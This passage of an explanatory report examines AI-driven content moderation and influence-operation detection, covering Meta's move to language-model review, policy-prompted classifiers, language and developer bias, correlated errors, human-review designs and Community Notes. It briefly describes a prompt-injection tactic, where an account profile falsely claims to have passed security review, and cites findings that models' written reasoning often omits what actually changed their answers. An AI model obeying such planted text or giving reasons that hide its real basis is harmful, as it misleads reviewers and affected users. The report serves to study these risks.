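Meta has disclosed the most about this. In March 2026, it announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). These vendors include Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Some employees think the rollout is too fast, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

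People still write the policies, test the systems and decide the most complex cases. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account and reports to law enforcement as examples of decisions that stay with people. The first example would still allow software to disable an account without human review unless the owner appeals.

Meta is more cautious about using automation against influence operations. It says it identified the networks in its August 2026 report through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. It uses automation mainly to stop known operators from returning, for instance by blocking most of Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them. Language models have a larger role against terrorist groups, such as the one mentioned earlier that lost about 9,000 accounts and other assets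 when it tried to return.

TikTok said in 2025 that automation took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules, though that figure includes removals by older kinds of software. AI companies use their own models to look for misuse. In June 2025, OpenAI described AI as a "force multiplier" for its investigators. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations with its model so that analysts can look for patterns without reading each one. Clio once turned up a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so checking conversations one at a time would have missed the network.

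### From a written policy to a label

Older classifiers learn a category from thousands of labeled examples. A language model can instead apply a rule that somebody has written out in its *prompt*, the text it receives as input. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for exactly this purpose. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A person writes the policy, with definitions, examples on both sides of the line and instructions for unclear cases.
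2. Software collects the evidence. It may also *retrieve* context, which means searching a database for relevant material, such as reports on earlier takedowns, and adding it to the prompt.
3. The model returns a label, usually with reasons and sometimes with a confidence score.
4. Another program acts on the label or sends the case to a reviewer.

The second step determines what the model can judge. The model could assess from a single post by "Heart of Texas" whether the text was hostile or false, but not whether a Texan had written it. A real Texan who posted the same words would get the same label. To assess whether an identity is false, the model needs evidence such as login records or the history of who ran the Page.

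A network is even harder to judge because of its size. If 500 accounts have each written 200 posts of 40 words, the posts total four million words. Someone has to condense them, perhaps with a coordination network, and the model then labels the summary. If the summary lists the shared slogans but omits that all 500 people belong to the same trade union, the model cannot identify the activity as an open campaign.

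Meta's system for detecting account takeovers is a good example of software that assesses behavior. It stopped a takeover after somebody logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. According to Meta, each action looks harmless to a person reviewing the account, but together they suggested theft. Detecting a takeover is more like investigating an influence operation than checking a post is, but it is easier than such an investigation because the system can compare the account's activity with its own past.

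The operators of accounts under review can also attack the procedure through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. An operator might write in a profile that the account has already passed a security review and needs no further checks. A human reviewer would ignore this or become suspicious, but a model might follow it. Meta describes a separate classifier that scans emails and search results for such instructions. Meta also removes content produced by known influence operations from its models' training data so that the operators cannot build their own slant into a model, but it can't do this for undiscovered operations.

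### Tests against people and older software

Meta's published results are encouraging, but they concern other kinds of abuse.

| Task | What the AI was compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing content policies | Human reviewers | 13% fewer errors, 10% more violations found |
| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Human review teams | Twice as many violations found, mistake rate more than 60% lower |
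| Finding accounts that impersonate celebrities | The period before the change | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities |
| Finding scams that steal login details | Existing review teams | 5,000 additional attempts found per day |

The first row comes from The Decoder and the others from Meta. Solicitation and general content enforcement depend mostly on what a post contains. The impersonation system also used profile details and posting patterns, which makes it the most relevant of the four. But it is fairly simple to judge whether an account is impersonating a famous singer, because the account can be compared with the real singer's, while an invented persona, such as a fake Texan, has no real counterpart.

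A relative improvement is also hard to interpret without the original error rate. If human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases, 13% fewer errors would still leave 8.7% of cases wrong, which affects a great many people on a platform of Meta's size. Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It trained its current model on moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). If moderators and senior reviewers make the same mistake, the model could learn it and the test could count it as correct.

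The experiment with adaptive bots that La Gatta and colleagues analyzed is a more direct test. They gave four language models a prompt with worked examples and asked which accounts were bots. Without further training, the models were close to useless. About half of the test accounts were bots, and Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of two Llama models, did no better than a coin toss, with a precision of 0.494 and a recall of 0.475. The larger Mistral model found 95% of the bots, but only because it labeled nearly every account a bot.

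Training on accounts from the experiment raised Llama's F1 from 0.484 to 0.749, the best result for any single detector. A much simpler random forest, which used features such as posting frequency, did nearly as well at 0.723, even though the bots had learned to avoid a detector of that type. Both models needed labeled examples from the campaign itself, which an investigator facing a new operation doesn't have.

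These models date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do now. The detectors also labeled accounts one at a time and did not have to work out that the 80 bots belonged to four campaigns of 20, a task nearer to what a takedown requires. None of these tests shows that a language model can reliably identify an unfamiliar influence operation from the evidence a platform holds.

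### How the verdict changes with language, developer and source

Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. This helps people whose posts used to go to reviewers who could not read them. But Meta's announcement gives no error rates by language, so readers cannot tell how accurate the systems are in each one.

The language of a question can change a model's answer about a conflict, whereas a bilingual person would normally give the same answer in either language. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. Estimates were 34% lower on average in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked.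 *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2024) found similar inconsistencies across 251 disputed territories when questions were asked in the languages of the countries that claim them.

The language of the prompt matters most when a classifier's policy requires judging truth or harm. It shouldn't affect a finding that two accounts share a phone, but it could easily affect a judgment about whether a post "distorts" the number of dead in an airstrike.

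A model's judgments also depend on who developed it. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) had models from several regions describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgments in the descriptions differed between Western and Chinese models, and within the same model across languages. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes ran seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the systems often differed on whether identical sentences were hate speech.

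Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. When no author was named, the models' ratings were very similar. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, agreement fell for all four models, and it fell most for the one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so a model does not necessarily favor its own country. An investigator who tells a model where an account comes from may therefore change how it judges the posts, even if origin is irrelevant under the policy.

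None of these experiments asked a model to identify an influence operation, and the models tested are one to three years old. Still, the experiments show what to test for. Giving investigators in several countries the same case files, as suggested earlier, would be expensive, but running the same test on models would be cheap. A researcher could take 100 files, translate each into four languages, attribute it to five countries and run three models on every version, which gives 6,000 verdicts. If changing only the named country changes a model's verdict, the model is using something the policy doesn't allow.

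Even software that returns only a similarity score can produce more false positives for one political group than another, and a seemingly technical choice of detector can determine which group that is. In the Telegram study by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the detector for similar meaning, which relied on a small language model, wrongly flagged none of the Israeli channels when used to search for a quiet campaign. The detector for similar wording, used to search for a louder campaign during the Iran–Israel war, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) but only 8% of the Palestinian and Arab channels. The two campaigns differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the detectors.

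### Shared models, written rules and stated reasons

If several platforms use the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three platforms each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary accounts. If their errors are independent, all three will flag about one in a million of the ordinary people who use them all. If the platforms run the same model on similar evidence, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred. Agreement between platforms, which gave some support to the takedown labels, would then be much weaker evidence.

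Platforms that buy models from different companies may still get many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. The largest platforms can at least avoid sharing one system by using their own models, but smaller platforms will probably have to rent theirs. RedUSERS reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini for moderation and later switched to its own model.

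A stronger argument for language models is that a company can publish the prompt they follow, whereas outsiders can't read a moderator's habits. For example, Meta's published rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), read literally, covers romance scams, but Meta still seems to reserve the label for influence operations. A model given only the published text would probably label some scammers as CIB. To prevent this, Meta would have to write down the unstated test its investigators apply. If Meta published that test, outsiders could debate the standard it actually uses.

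A written rule doesn't fully determine the verdict, however, because the model's training also influences it, and the model's stated reasons may not reveal this. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions that included a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

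A model could write that an account looks coordinated because of its posting times when the verdict actually depended on the text being in Russian. The account holder would then spend her appeal explaining her posting times, and even a good explanation might not change the verdict. The model's stated reasons are still useful as claims to check, because a reviewer can see whether the accounts really did post within five minutes of each other. To find out what caused the verdict, the reviewer has to change one fact, such as the language, and run the case again.

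The biggest effect may be on who is able to apply such a label. A government that wanted to sort a million accounts into loyal citizens and foreign agents once needed a large staff, but can now give a model a page of instructions. The same model could apply either Meta's definition of foreign interference or Singapore's, and would label the exiles and freelancers discussed earlier differently under each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases in which people tried to use its models for surveillance systems that identify and monitor dissidents.

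Platforms are not neutral either when they define influence operations. Mannocci and colleagues conclude that the companies' definitions respond mainly to practical and immediate needs and lack theoretical rigor. A person applying a rule can sometimes notice that it produces an absurd result and ask a manager about it, but a model that follows the rule consistently will repeat the result in every similar case unless someone has told it when to stop.

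### Keeping the verdict with people

One design has the model report only observations, for example that 40 accounts used the same device, posted identical text on 31 occasions and listed Texas as their location while logging in from elsewhere. An investigator then checks these observations and decides whether they amount to a violation. The model can read far more posts than a person can, and each observation is easier to verify than a verdict. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also advise against using any of their detectors without human review.

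The main objection to human review is that the reviewer may approve whatever the model sends. Omissions in the model's output can also sway the decision, and the number of cases makes careful checking difficult. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 10,890 accounts, 9,990 of them wrongly. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 1,815 hours, or about a year for one employee. Ten seconds per account would be too little for a meaningful review.

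Another design lets the model abstain on difficult accounts and pass them to people. Suppose it labels 800 of 1,000 accounts with a 2% error rate, making 16 mistakes, and passes on the other 200. If it would have mislabeled 30% of those 200, labeling them too would have added 60 mistakes.

This works only if the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and the bot experiment gives some reason to doubt that. La Gatta and colleagues retrained each detector on the accounts it had labeled with a confidence above 0.7. Reliable labels should have improved the detectors, but the best gain in F1 was 2.9%, and in one case the score fell by 6.8%. Retraining on accounts that people had reported worked better, with a gain of up to 20%, although it made the Llama model worse on two of the days. Confidence can also vary by language. If a model is less confident in Amharic than in English,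 decisions about people who write in Amharic, and about the operations that target them, will take longer.

A panel of different models is meant to cancel out individual errors. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three are instead wrong together in 5% of cases, because they learned the same stereotype of a troll, and the rest of their errors are independent, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. Most of those mistakes would be unanimous, so they would look like the panel's most certain verdicts.

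In the bot experiment, a simple majority vote of the retrained detectors had an F1 of 0.738, slightly below the 0.749 of Llama alone. A weighted average was more precise than Llama but found fewer bots. Before retraining, two of the detectors had agreed on 94.9% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.74, because both labelled almost every account a bot. A company that chose its panel by agreement would have picked the worst pair. When models disagree, sending the case to a person is probably more useful than settling it by a vote.

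### Community Notes

X's Community Notes lets volunteers, rather than the company or a model, decide which posts get added context. Volunteers write short notes on a post, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch. After Meta announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States, it began testing a version of Community Notes there in 2025, using X's published algorithm.

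The algorithm predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a viewpoint scale that the algorithm learns from past ratings. The remaining support goes into iₙ, the note's own helpfulness. X's basic rule is to show a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

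Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and raters on the left and right have viewpoints of −1 and 1. Nine people on the left rate a note 1, and one on the right rates it 0. The average is 0.9, so the note would easily win an ordinary vote. But the ratings fit exactly with fₙ = −0.5 and iₙ = 0.3, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 is 0. The algorithm attributes most of the support to shared politics, and the note stays hidden. A second note that everybody rates 0.8 gets an iₙ of 0.6 and appears, despite its lower average. (The real system also pulls these values toward zero and applies further checks.)

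Notes seem to work when people see them. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues found in survey experiments that people who saw a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the substance of a misleading post. But few notes appear, and many come after most people have already seen the post. According to *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which at least one was proposed. A true note that one side refuses to accept can remain hidden indefinitely, and this is quite likely to happen to notes about foreign interference.

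Since July 2025, X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting outside developers' AI programs propose them on posts where users have asked for one. X marks these notes as AI-written, and only people can rate them. *Supernotes* tested a related system in which a language model drafted many notes from those that volunteers had already proposed, and a second program, trained on millions of past ratings, picked the draft most likely to win support across viewpoints. Participants compared the results with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the AI version 75.2% of the time.

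This is good evidence that AI can write notes people like, but it doesn't show that the notes are accurate. A program that learns from ratings may learn to be agreeable at the expense of accuracy. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), whose contributors include members of X's team, acknowledges that AI might write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Volunteers could also receive more drafts than they have time to check.

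Community Notes is more fundamentally limited in identifying influence operations because its raters see only the post and the sources the note links to. They can judge whether a video is old or a quotation invented, but they can't see who administers a Page or which accounts share a phone. A note can report that a news site belongs to a Russian contractor after someone else has discovered it, but the volunteers could hardly have discovered it themselves.

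An influence operation could also game the rule that raters with opposing viewpoints must agree. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran "Heart of Texas" and "United Muslims of America" at the same time. A patient operator could likewise build two groups of rater accounts that consistently disagree for months, then have both approve the same note. X makes this harder by requiring new contributors to earn the right to write notes and by looking for suspicious rating patterns. But it can't know that agreement across viewpoints is genuine without first knowing that the raters are genuine.
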